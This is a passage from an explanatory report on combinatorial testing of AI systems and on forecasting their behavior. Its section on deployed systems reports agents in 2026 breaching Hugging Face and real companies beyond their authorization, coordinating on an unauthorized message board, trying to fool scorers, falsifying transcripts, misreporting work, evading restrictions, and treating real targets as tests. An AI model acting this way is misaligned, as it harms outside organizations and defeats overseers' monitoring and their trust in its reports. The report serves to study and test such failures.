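For any two switches, all four ways of setting them appear somewhere in the table. A set of tests with this property is a *covering array* of strength 2. In an array of strength t, every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test, which testers call full *t-way coverage*. These four tests would expose any fault that needs only two particular settings, but would miss one that needs all three switches on.

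The method needs fewer tests because each one includes many combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array for ten on-off settings. Its 13 tests include every on-off combination of any three settings, whereas testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests.

### How many factors a failure involves

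The right strength depends on how many factors it takes to trigger a failure, and hardly anyone had studied this when NIST began to do so in 1999. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data. They compared the counts with earlier ones for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide adds two more kinds of software and gives the share of failures that a given number of factors, or fewer, could trigger:

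| Software | 1 factor | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

Most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* page, testing all combinations of four to six factors gives very strong assurance but does not guarantee finding every defect.

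The evidence behind these percentages is limited. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions. The browser and server reports were sometimes unclear about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so some of the highest numbers may be too high. The data also include only failures that somebody noticed. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in the guide that testing and use remove the simple failures first, leaving those that need more factors.

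They also offer a partial explanation for the rule. Programs make decisions at branches, such as "if pressure is below 10", and most branches depend on only a few variables. Of 7,685 branch conditions in avionics software, 74% used one variable and 98% used three or fewer.

This explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which has no such branches. Any word of the sister's text can affect any word of the reply. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of the factors behind language-model failures, and some known failures don't fit the rule well. Models followed each instruction less reliably as prompts contained more instructions, and Astra answered a question easily until it required three more facts. These failures seem to depend on how much the model has to handle at once, which covering every pair or triple doesn't test. The clinic's developer could partly allow for this by adding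 the number of applicable rules as a factor.

### Ten factors at the clinic

Suppose the developer lists ten factors: language, channel, who is writing, how serious the danger is, what the patient's record contains, which of the clinic's instructions applies, the time of day, the writer's mood, the length of the conversation so far, and how directly the writer describes the problem. Each has four values, with email as a fourth channel, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 ways to set them, which gives 720 pairs of values. There are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 ways to set them, which gives 7,680 triples.

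Covering all the pairs takes at least 16 tests, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values and each test contains only one of them. For triples the minimum is 64. Real arrays are somewhat larger, since the tests can't avoid repeating some combinations. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the sizes known at the time. In the last column below, the lower number is the minimum size that had been proved necessary, and the higher is the size of the smallest array then known.

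| Strength | Combinations to cover | Simple minimum | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 19–24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 76–112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 304–508 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864–11,197 |

A developer could run 112 conversations in an afternoon. Strength 6, which would have caught every failure in the NIST data, takes thousands.

The smallest arrays aren't always easy to get. According to Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, the published tables of best sizes don't include the arrays, and those in NIST's library are sometimes much larger. The array in the NIST guide covers all of the clinic's triples in 151 tests, while 151 combinations picked at random would leave about 9% of them untested. Kuhn and colleagues say that covering every triple with random tests takes over 900 tests, though simple probability suggests that about 600 would be enough half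 the time.

An array of 24 tests that covers every pair includes at most 2,880 of the 7,680 triples, so it may never combine a serious danger, a record that lists a relevant drug and the instruction about medication, which is the combination that makes the sister's text hard. It also has too few tests to forecast the untested conversations with an additive model, which has 31 unknown numbers here. Covering arrays are good for finding failures, but a developer who wants to estimate each factor's effect needs more tests.

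The guarantee that coverage provides also depends on how the tester divides a situation into factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, illustrates this with altered images and questions. If the tester treats the image alteration as one factor and the text alteration as another, covering all pairs means trying every image alteration with every text alteration. If the tester splits each alteration into its type and its severity, a smaller array can cover all pairs, but it guarantees less.

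A developer can treat the clinic's three rules as one factor with eight values or as three factors with two values each. If the rules are one factor, covering all pairs means testing all eight combinations of rules in every language, which takes at least 32 tests and includes conversations where all three rules apply. If they are three factors, covering all pairs can take as few as 12 tests, none of which has to involve all three rules. The developer could truthfully report full pairwise coverage either way.

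Some combinations are also impossible, such as a patient asking as his own relative, and the tester has to exclude them. According to *SeqTG* (2026), finding the smallest array under such constraints is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for large problems. In practice, software finds arrays that are small enough.

### Measuring coverage of data

The same counting can describe data that somebody has already collected. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a data set D as

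CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. For the clinic's original 96 kinds of conversation, with each rule as a two-valued factor, there are 66 pairs and 164 triples. The developer's 51 tests cover all 66 pairs and 148 of the triples, so pairwise coverage is 100% and three-way coverage is 90%. Both numbers sound reassuring. But the sister's text contains ten triples, and the developer has tested only three of them. The other seven, such as Vietnamese with both danger and privacy at stake, make up almost half of the 16 that are missing.

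Lanus and colleagues adapted the measure in 2021 to compare two data sets, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. If S is the training data and T the data the system meets in use, their set-difference coverage is

SDCCₜ = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that occur in use but not in training. The measure is 0 if training included every combination that occurs in use, and 1 if it included none. If the assistant had trained on the same 51 kinds of conversation that the developer tested, the sister's text would score 0 for pairs and 0.7 for triples. A month of use that included all 96 kinds would score only about 0.1 for triples, so the developer should compute the measure for single conversations as well as for the whole month. The measure also counts a triple that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a thousand times.

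It is less certain whether these coverage numbers predict errors. Lanus and colleagues found that data sets with greater coverage produced better models, which agrees with Uselis and colleagues' results on image networks. But high coverage can also be useless, as it was for the small transformers that got every untrained sequence wrong. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes the safest use of coverage, which is to describe the part of the input space where nobody has yet shown that a system works.

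Other methods count combinations inside the network instead. DeepCT, described in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), keeps a table of which combinations of neuron activity have occurred and generates inputs to fill the gaps, so nobody has to list factors. However, *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which increasing neuron coverage did not necessarily help find defects. *RACC* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety tests for language models, measuring which pairs of safety-related internal features the test prompts activate together. This could reveal that a long list of harmful requests keeps activating the same few features, but increasing this kind of coverage may not help find failures either.

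*M³-Test* addresses this doubt by running a complete library of altered inputs and measuring how many of the actual failures a smaller set of tests would have found. The clinic's developer could do the same. The original version has only 96 kinds of conversation, so the developer could easily run them all and see how many of the failures a 12-test array would have caught. If the array missed most of them, there would be little reason to trust a pairwise array on the million combinations of the ten-factor version.

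### Tests for agents

Recent safety tests for AI agents usually vary only a few factors systematically. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses an automated system to generate 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of 16 kinds of risk. It runs each scenario in both a "trust" context and a "warning" context, for 2,144 conversations per tested model. This covers every pairing of risk and context. Other features of the scenarios also vary, but the design doesn't guarantee any particular combination of them.

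*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) runs each scenario in three settings. In the first, the user has a legitimate task and the software tools work normally. In the second, the user is hostile. In the third, the user may be hostile and some of the tools' results have been altered. This leaves out the fourth combination, an honest user with altered tool results. If an agent fails only in the third setting, the tester can't tell whether the altered results alone caused the failure or whether it also required a hostile user.

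A language model can also propose the scenarios. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), researchers give a model a list of an agent's tools and ask which sequences of tool calls a real user might trigger and how each could end badly. They also encourage the model to vary the sequence length and the kind of user, such as a nonprofit's treasurer paying out grants. This is a good way to find situations a tester wouldn't have imagined. But a list of scenarios alone doesn't provide a coverage figure, and its contents depend on the model that wrote it, as ConflictScope's conflicts did.

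*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing has mostly aimed for diverse inputs and doesn't predict how interactions affect a model's behavior. So when the tester finds a failure, the array alone doesn't explain it. The four-cell tests of conflicting rules are better for explaining failures.

### What zero failures can show

Ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, so one test of each triple is enough, but a language model may give different results. If the assistant omits the warning 30% of the time when some triple is present, a single test of that triple will pass 70% of the time. In an array of 112 tests, each triple appears less than twice on average.

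If each independent trial has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large, this chance falls to 5% at a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Many tests are much smaller than that. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), AI safety institutes in Singapore and South Korea ran each scenario ten times per model. If all ten runs are safe, the true failure rate in that scenario could still be 26% (the 3/n rule gives 30% because it is only approximate for small n). *ForesightSafety-SAGE* has 67 scenarios for each kind of risk and context, so even with zero failures, the true rate could still be about 4.4%.

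The rule counts only trials in which the failure could have happened. The two institutes separately report the safety criteria that didn't apply, so that an agent doesn't look safe just because it never took the step that could have been unsafe. In Jaipersaud and Creager's unopened mailboxes, only about 16 runs in 100 reached the choice between harm and refusal, so only those runs count. If all 16 had ended in refusal, the rate of harm among runs that reach the choice could still be 17%.

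To bring the possible failure rate for every triple at the clinic below 1%, each triple would have to appear in 300 tests. This would take at least 19,200 conversations, which is feasible and under 2% of the full million. Even then, each figure would be an average over the other seven factors, so the rate could be much higher in some situations that contain the triple.

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conversations being forecast, but rare combinations appear in an array about as often as common ones. So even if all 112 tests pass, the developer can't conclude that the assistant fails in fewer than 3% of real conversations with the clinic's patients. The developer needs a random sample of real conversations to estimate that rate, and the array to look for failures in combinations that such a sample would rarely contain.

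### What the tester must decide and record

The choice of factors and their values matters most. Kuhn and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a single-factor failure. Its software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. No array would have caught this unless somebody had listed the higher velocity as a value. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. Some of these factors are indirect, and testing can find the bugs only if the indirect factors are present.

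The clinic's developer might ask a translator to write the Vietnamese test messages and get perfect spelling with every tone mark, but people often leave tone marks out when they text. The array varies tone marks only if they are on the list, so the record should include what the tester held constant as well as what varied.

Values are also a problem because each one stands for a range of cases. Software testers divide a continuous quantity into classes and assume that if the program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all. "Serious danger" in an array might mean a headache after a double dose of blood thinner, chest pain, or a child who has swallowed pills, and the assistant may not treat these alike. As with phrasings of a message, testing different examples is more informative than repeating the same one.

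The tester also chooses the strength, which can differ between groups of factors. NIST's free tool for generating arrays can cover some factors more thoroughly than others. The developer could ask for every combination of the four factors that matter most (who is writing, danger, record and instruction) and only pairs for the rest. This takes at least 256 tests and ensures that a relative's message about a serious danger appears with every combination of record and instruction.

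Then someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Kuhn and colleagues say the method's most glaring problem is that testers must know the correct result for every test, since generating 1,000 tests is little help otherwise. One of their remedies is to check conditions that must hold for every input. They report that tests of smart cards with such checks could find 80% to 90% of errors. The clinic could check that no reply names a drug from the patient's record to anyone else, and that every reply to a serious danger says to call an ambulance. Both checks apply to every test in the array, but a reply can pass both and still be confusing or unkind. If a judge model decides which replies fail, its verdicts may depend on how many rules it sees, so the test record should include its instructions.

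Conversations also happen in order, and an ordinary array doesn't account for that order. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. The 2010 guide describes a separate kind of array that covers the orders in which events occur. The developer could use one to vary whether the sister mentions the double dose before or after she asks about the drug.

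*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* is a reasonable model for what to record. For each case, it keeps the attack plan, a log of every tool call with both the original and the altered result, the whole conversation, and the program that checked for a violation. The clinic's developer should also record the model version, the list of factors and values, the excluded combinations, the strength, and the number of runs of each test. If the assistant later fails a patient in a combination that the array supposedly covered, the developer can use these records to check whether the list lacked a factor or the tests had too few runs.

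## What deployed systems have shown

Outsiders seldom learn how a commercial AI system behaved in situations its developer did not foresee. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of agents that went beyond what their developers had authorized. The companies were testing most of these agents rather than offering them to customers, usually without the safeguards that protect customers, but the agents reached the internet and affected real organizations.

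### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. Some got online anyway, and between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the independent evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

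In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. The figures support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join. The three circumstances probably reinforced one another, since an agent with a solvable task has little reason to look for help, and an agent with little time may stop before finding any. A test that lacked one of them might not have led to the incident.

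OpenAI built a test of this tendency only after the incident, but parts of the combination had already occurred in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving one another notes and getting online since May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing the systems around them. OpenAI believes the unauthorized messaging generalized from training in which agents had a tool for working together. That training is equally consistent with two rules, "cooperate through the tool provided" and "cooperate however you can." The agents combined their skills without difficulty, so this looks more like underdetermination than a failure to compose.

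METR found that the task told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, while some refused. One hesitated until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it took as authorization. The share of agents active on the message board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Because the runs were far from independent, a failure rate measured on agents working alone would not have predicted what the group did.

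Accounts of the agents' motive changed within a month. In July, Fortune (2026) described agents looking for the test's answers, perhaps without considering this cheating. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In an account published the same day, OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary motive, though it also described the agents' interest in the scoring. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, both of which a forecaster would want to know.

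### Claude in a misconfigured exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In one incident, Claude accessed several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another, harmful software it had published ran on 15 real computers.

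Each run combined an instruction to break into a fictional company's computers with a false statement that the environment was a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the exercise had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look. In two of the three incidents, Claude turned to real targets after it had trouble reaching the fictional one.

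Nobody had tested that combination on purpose, because both companies believed the connection was closed. Nobody had listed an open connection as a possible value, just as nobody had listed the Ariane 5 rocket's higher velocity, so no covering array would have included either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, and thinks a prompt that stated which systems were off limits would probably have prevented them. But the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

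Newer models may behave better, but Anthropic cautions that the comparison was not controlled. Each model was in a different scenario, so the reports can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scenario. A training set in which Spanish appears only in text messages has the same problem.

### When a model thinks it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Published counts are sparse and depend on what the model writes. In one workplace simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It could have suspected a test in the other eight without writing it down, or mentioned it in the 12 without acting on it. Anthropic's report gives no general rate, but its six runs show that a model can also mistake a real situation for a test.

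What the model believes and what is true are separate circumstances:

| | Model takes the situation for a test | Model takes the situation for real |
|---|---|---|
| **It is a test** | An evaluation the model has recognized | A convincing simulation |
| **It is real** | Mythos 5 publishing harmful software | Ordinary use, when the model judges correctly |

A developer's tests cover only how a system behaves while being tested, but the forecast concerns its behavior outside tests. More tests of the usual kind don't help, because they change other conditions but never whether the system is being tested. In a two-by-two grid with tested and untested conditions as the rows, the whole untested row is missing, which is worse than having to infer one cell from the other three.

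The effect of evaluation awareness depends on the task, so a fixed correction for it wouldn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's exercise, believing that the targets were simulated made attacking them seem permissible. In a simulation that tempts a model to commit blackmail, the same belief might make the model behave better. Because the belief can interact with the goal, the tools and the instructions, a correction estimated from one kind of task could shift predictions in the wrong direction for another.

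Beliefs about grading have similar effects. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out the hidden text for their tasks early on. According to METR, they could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought a scorer would check how they had obtained it. Much of their later activity was an attempt to satisfy or fool this scorer, which didn't exist in OpenAI's version.

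Some agents expected their records to be read and looked for ways to falsify them, which also affected the evidence. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Most of the search was done by AI agents, which could have missed other alterations.

The clinic's developer can't make a test real, but can vary how much it looks like a test. The sister's text combines an overdose, a revealing medical record and a closed phone line, which is the sort of dilemma a test author would invent, so the assistant might think she is invented too. Real messages that patients have agreed to share, including dull and misspelled ones, would make a useful comparison. If the assistant behaves differently on the polished messages, the developer should trust those results less.

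### Findings before release and conduct afterward

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after internal tests caught a problem. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

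The tests evidently combined a demanding task, useful tools and a limit on authority, since the problem appears only when all three are present. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Greater persistence may therefore have weakened restraint, but OpenAI still has to investigate the cause. Both articles rely on a Wall Street Journal report and neither gives failure rates, so outsiders can't tell which circumstances mattered most.

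The regression also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that Astra kept to its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct. That result was weak evidence about the next version of Astra, even though the two versions share a name and presumably much of their training.

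A good result on one dangerous combination may not carry over to another. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 get perfect scores on its blackmail test, but both gained access to real companies' systems in the misconfigured exercises. These results are consistent because the blackmail test, unlike the exercises, has no fictional company to attack and no false statement about the internet. But a forecast that treated the perfect score as a measure of general restraint would have been a bad one.

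In August, OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also expected staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alerts were false. Later events partly tested this forecast. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

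California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 and described this episode in the complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behavior within minutes but the run continued for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and the alert may not have been in the most severe class. If the account is right, detection worked about as well as OpenAI had predicted, but stopping the run took much longer than OpenAI's rule for severe alerts allows.

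### What the cases leave out

Forecasters need to know how often similar runs went well, but case reports rarely include that number. Anthropic's report does, and puts failures at about one run in 23,500. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) apparently covers the same study and names Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the models involved.

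Both rates could be correct, because they describe different mixtures of runs. Most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs probably never gave the model an open connection and a reason to use it, so they are weak evidence of what it does when it has both. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but METR could not publish the exact number, so there is no exact rate for the July attack.

The public cases are also a selected group. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, so those cases might never have become public without the company's own review. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a fourth case followed in September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that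 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial. The few that get a full report are likely to be the most dramatic, which makes them poor evidence of how common each cause is.

The reports also don't usually separate the effect of an unfamiliar combination from that of a missing safeguard or a bad instruction. OpenAI came closest in its test after the incident, where agents were less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the software and system prompt of a released product. The largest drop was more than a hundredfold. Missing safeguards therefore mattered a great deal, but the test changed the software and the prompt together, so it doesn't show which one helped. A hundredfold drop might also be too small for a large group, because it would still leave seven attackers where there had been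 700, and a single agent can find a way in and tell the others. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents, but its report describes no experiment that restored them and changed nothing else.

Outsiders may soon be able to do more of this work. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and look for the causes of the worst ones in training and deployment. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has begun a pilot program that gives four outside groups, including METR, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But Apollo Research, another of the four, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

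The cause of a failure is easiest to find while the model can still be run. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model behind it, so METR could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the model under different conditions. The clinic's developer should keep every released version of the assistant, along with a log that includes conversations where nothing went wrong. If the assistant failed the sister, the developer could resend her message to the same version in English, with the phone line open, or without the instruction about medication, and see which change brought the warning back.

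## Do findings on grammar and arithmetic carry over to values?

The clinic's developer can replay the sister's message only after the assistant has failed her. To predict that failure, the developer has to rely on research, and most of the well-controlled research on new combinations uses commands, sums and picture labels, each of which has one correct answer. It is disputable whether the findings also hold for values, meaning how a model weighs considerations such as privacy and safety.

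### Why they might carry over

A language model stores its grammar, arithmetic and tendency to warn people in the same weights, and gradient descent updates those weights by the same rule whatever an example is about. Some limits on generalization also come from the data alone. Examples covering three of the four combinations of two binary features don't determine the output for the fourth, whether the outputs are color names or refusals.

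The breadth of training data seems to matter for both grammar and values. Small networks learned to combine "jump" with other words once their training included many more verbs. Kutasov and colleagues blamed much of the Claude 4 models' misconduct as agents on safety training that was almost all chat.

Both fields also show additive structure. A sum of parts explained about half the variation in image models' representations, and Jaipersaud and Creager got a similar figure, .558, for one model's choices between goals and harms. They note that the additive rule is also a classic model of human judgment. The two goals they took from earlier safety experiments are near the middle of the model's scale of importance. The rule therefore predicts that in variants of those experiments, harm should become more likely as the goal becomes more important, and less likely as it becomes less important.

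*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* is the largest study of how values affect one another. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and trained copies of four open models on one value at a time. They then measured how far each copy acted on the other values in 11,188 invented conflicts. A score of 0.5 means training on one value closed half the remaining gap on another, and −1 means the copy never acted on the other value.

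They then tried to forecast these scores without using the trained copies. They had each model write replies for and against every value and recorded its internal activity. The forecast assumed that training on one value would help another if the two had similar activity patterns. The best forecast had a rank correlation of .45 with the real scores. The maximum possible was about .89, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while the effect of training on one and testing the other can change when they are swapped. The similarities followed much the same pattern across models and training methods, with an average correlation of .84.

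The researchers also trained an eight-billion-parameter model separately on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on sets with more similar activity patterns returned more reliably (correlation .43). A developer can therefore learn something about how values will combine before training on them, though a correlation of this size leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

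### When the parts don't settle the answer

Many philosophers deny that a conflict of values can be resolved by applying a rule, the way 68 + 57 can be worked out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, W. D. Ross accepted general principles about prima facie duties, which hold unless a more important duty conflicts with them, but did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Jonathan Dancy goes further, and PhilPapers' *moral particularism* quotes his view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count on the other side. For example, confidentiality is normally a reason for the clinic's assistant to withhold a drug's name, but that reason may disappear if the sister hands her brother the drug every morning.

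*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of wholes whose value isn't the sum of their parts' values, such as a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than either is alone. Additivity also matters to what Shelly Kagan called contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in one factor and infer from the difference how much that factor matters in general. A tester who changes one feature of a conversation and applies the result everywhere makes the same kind of inference.

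A developer can still forecast what a model will do. Jaipersaud and Creager predicted choices without deciding which were right, and a model can weigh considerations additively even if morality doesn't work that way. But such a model would choose wrongly where considerations interact, so the forecast could be accurate while the behavior was bad. Compositional generalization means correct behavior, so no one can measure it for a conflict that has no agreed answer. Some conflicts do have one. In the case of the sister's text, few people would object to telling her to call an ambulance and disclosing nothing.

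### Labels for values

Lake and Baroni knew the parts of SCAN's commands because they wrote the list of commands, but nobody has such a list for values. In a study that forecast the effects of training on 66 values, the correlation fell from .45 to .05 when the researchers instead compared the values' written descriptions. On that evidence, a developer who assumes that training on "protect the vulnerable" will strengthen "warn of danger" because the two sound alike is almost guessing.

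Jagadeesh and colleagues drew their fifteen traits from concerns that recur in writing about AI safety. Scores on their trait test had an average correlation of .25 with other evaluations, while those evaluations had an average correlation of about .10 with one another, so the trait labels evidently capture something. But the trait that best matched a test of compliance with OpenAI's rules was "anti-hierarchy governance", which few people would have guessed. It was the best of seven, so the strength of the match may be partly due to chance.

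Opinions raise the same difficulty. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained models to match the distribution of people's survey answers. The models generalized to new questions in the same field, and to other fields when the topics were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. They also got worse in ways that would be hard to predict from the survey topics, such as losing creative ability.

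Skills and values differ in this respect only by degree. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, two separately trained prompt blocks were both accurately labeled "swaps neighboring digits", yet one usually could not replace the other in combinations. For both skills and values, measurements of the model are a better guide to its behavior than the names we give them.

### Averages and rare failures

A network that gets 98% of SCAN right has nearly mastered it, but an assistant that gives 98% of urgent warnings fails to warn one in fifty callers who need it. A forecast designed to predict average performance can fail to predict these cases even when it fits the data well.

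*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a formula that shows how. It assumes that a model sometimes decides by a coin flip and otherwise follows scores like Jaipersaud and Creager's:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(score of i − score of j)

α is the share of choices the model makes by coin flip. If α is 4%, the model picks the worse option at least 2% of the time, however far apart the scores are. A forecaster who left out the coin flips and saw 98% correct choices would infer a lead of about 3.9. If a much more serious danger added 4 to that lead, the forecast failure rate would be about one in 2,700, but the real rate would still be one in 50. As the paper's title indicates, several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one. A ranking that the model follows only occasionally could cause the same forecasting error as the coin flips.

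Tests of skills can also miss rare errors, but an occasional wrong sum rarely matters as much as a rare bad choice in a severe case. To correct for this weakness in tests of values, a developer needs to repeat trials on severe cases enough times to observe the rare choices directly.

### Tests and pretraining

The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whether or not the question is a test, so a model that suspects a test has no reason to answer differently unless it is hiding its ability. But suspecting a test can change how a model acts, as when Mythos 5 published harmful software while believing it was in a simulation.

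Pretraining probably helps models generalize values more than it helps them with invented commands like "dax twice", which no one had written about. Novels, advice columns, court judgments and codes of nursing ethics contain many cases in which someone must weigh privacy against danger. A model may have read about a nurse who told a relative to call an ambulance without mentioning the patient's record. Exposure to such cases would help explain why trait training on health conversations alone also improved behavior in other fields.

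Pretraining text also contains people who choose badly and many stories about AI that deceives its makers. It contains much less about an assistant that has software tools, a clinic's instructions and a patient's record all at once. Pretraining is therefore a good reason to expect sensible behavior in familiar human dilemmas, but a weaker one in situations that arise only for AI systems.

### Plus, quus and the rule behind the warnings

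A model that passes every test might still be following the wrong rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked to add 68 and 57, the person answers 125. A skeptic objects that nothing in the person's past use of "plus" shows that they meant addition. They might have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Both rules fit every sum the person had done before.

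Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to language models. Any training set or benchmark is finite, so success on it can't establish which rule a model follows. The developer can rule out "warn the patient" with one example of a warning to a relative, but endless other rules also fit that example. Barman and colleagues discuss addition and the word "every" rather than values, but they hold that the argument applies to any expression, which would include "warn". An assistant that has warned the right person 10,000 times may follow a rule that lapses under some condition absent from all of those conversations.

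Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the skeptic. One is that the model has a disposition to add, which extends to new numbers, but the skeptic can ask whether the disposition is to add or to "quadd". Another is that designers can build in a bias toward the right rule. Barman and colleagues answer that a network can run a procedure programmed into it without being able to learn new rules. A third reply relies on a theory of learning in which the learner keeps a general claim until a counterexample appears. This assumes that the words in the claim keep their meaning as cases accumulate, which the skeptic disputes.

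Kripke's own answer is that the members of a community settle which answers count as correct by correcting one another. Barman and colleagues note that a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments. The clinic could come closer to a real practice if its nurses kept correcting the assistant after release.

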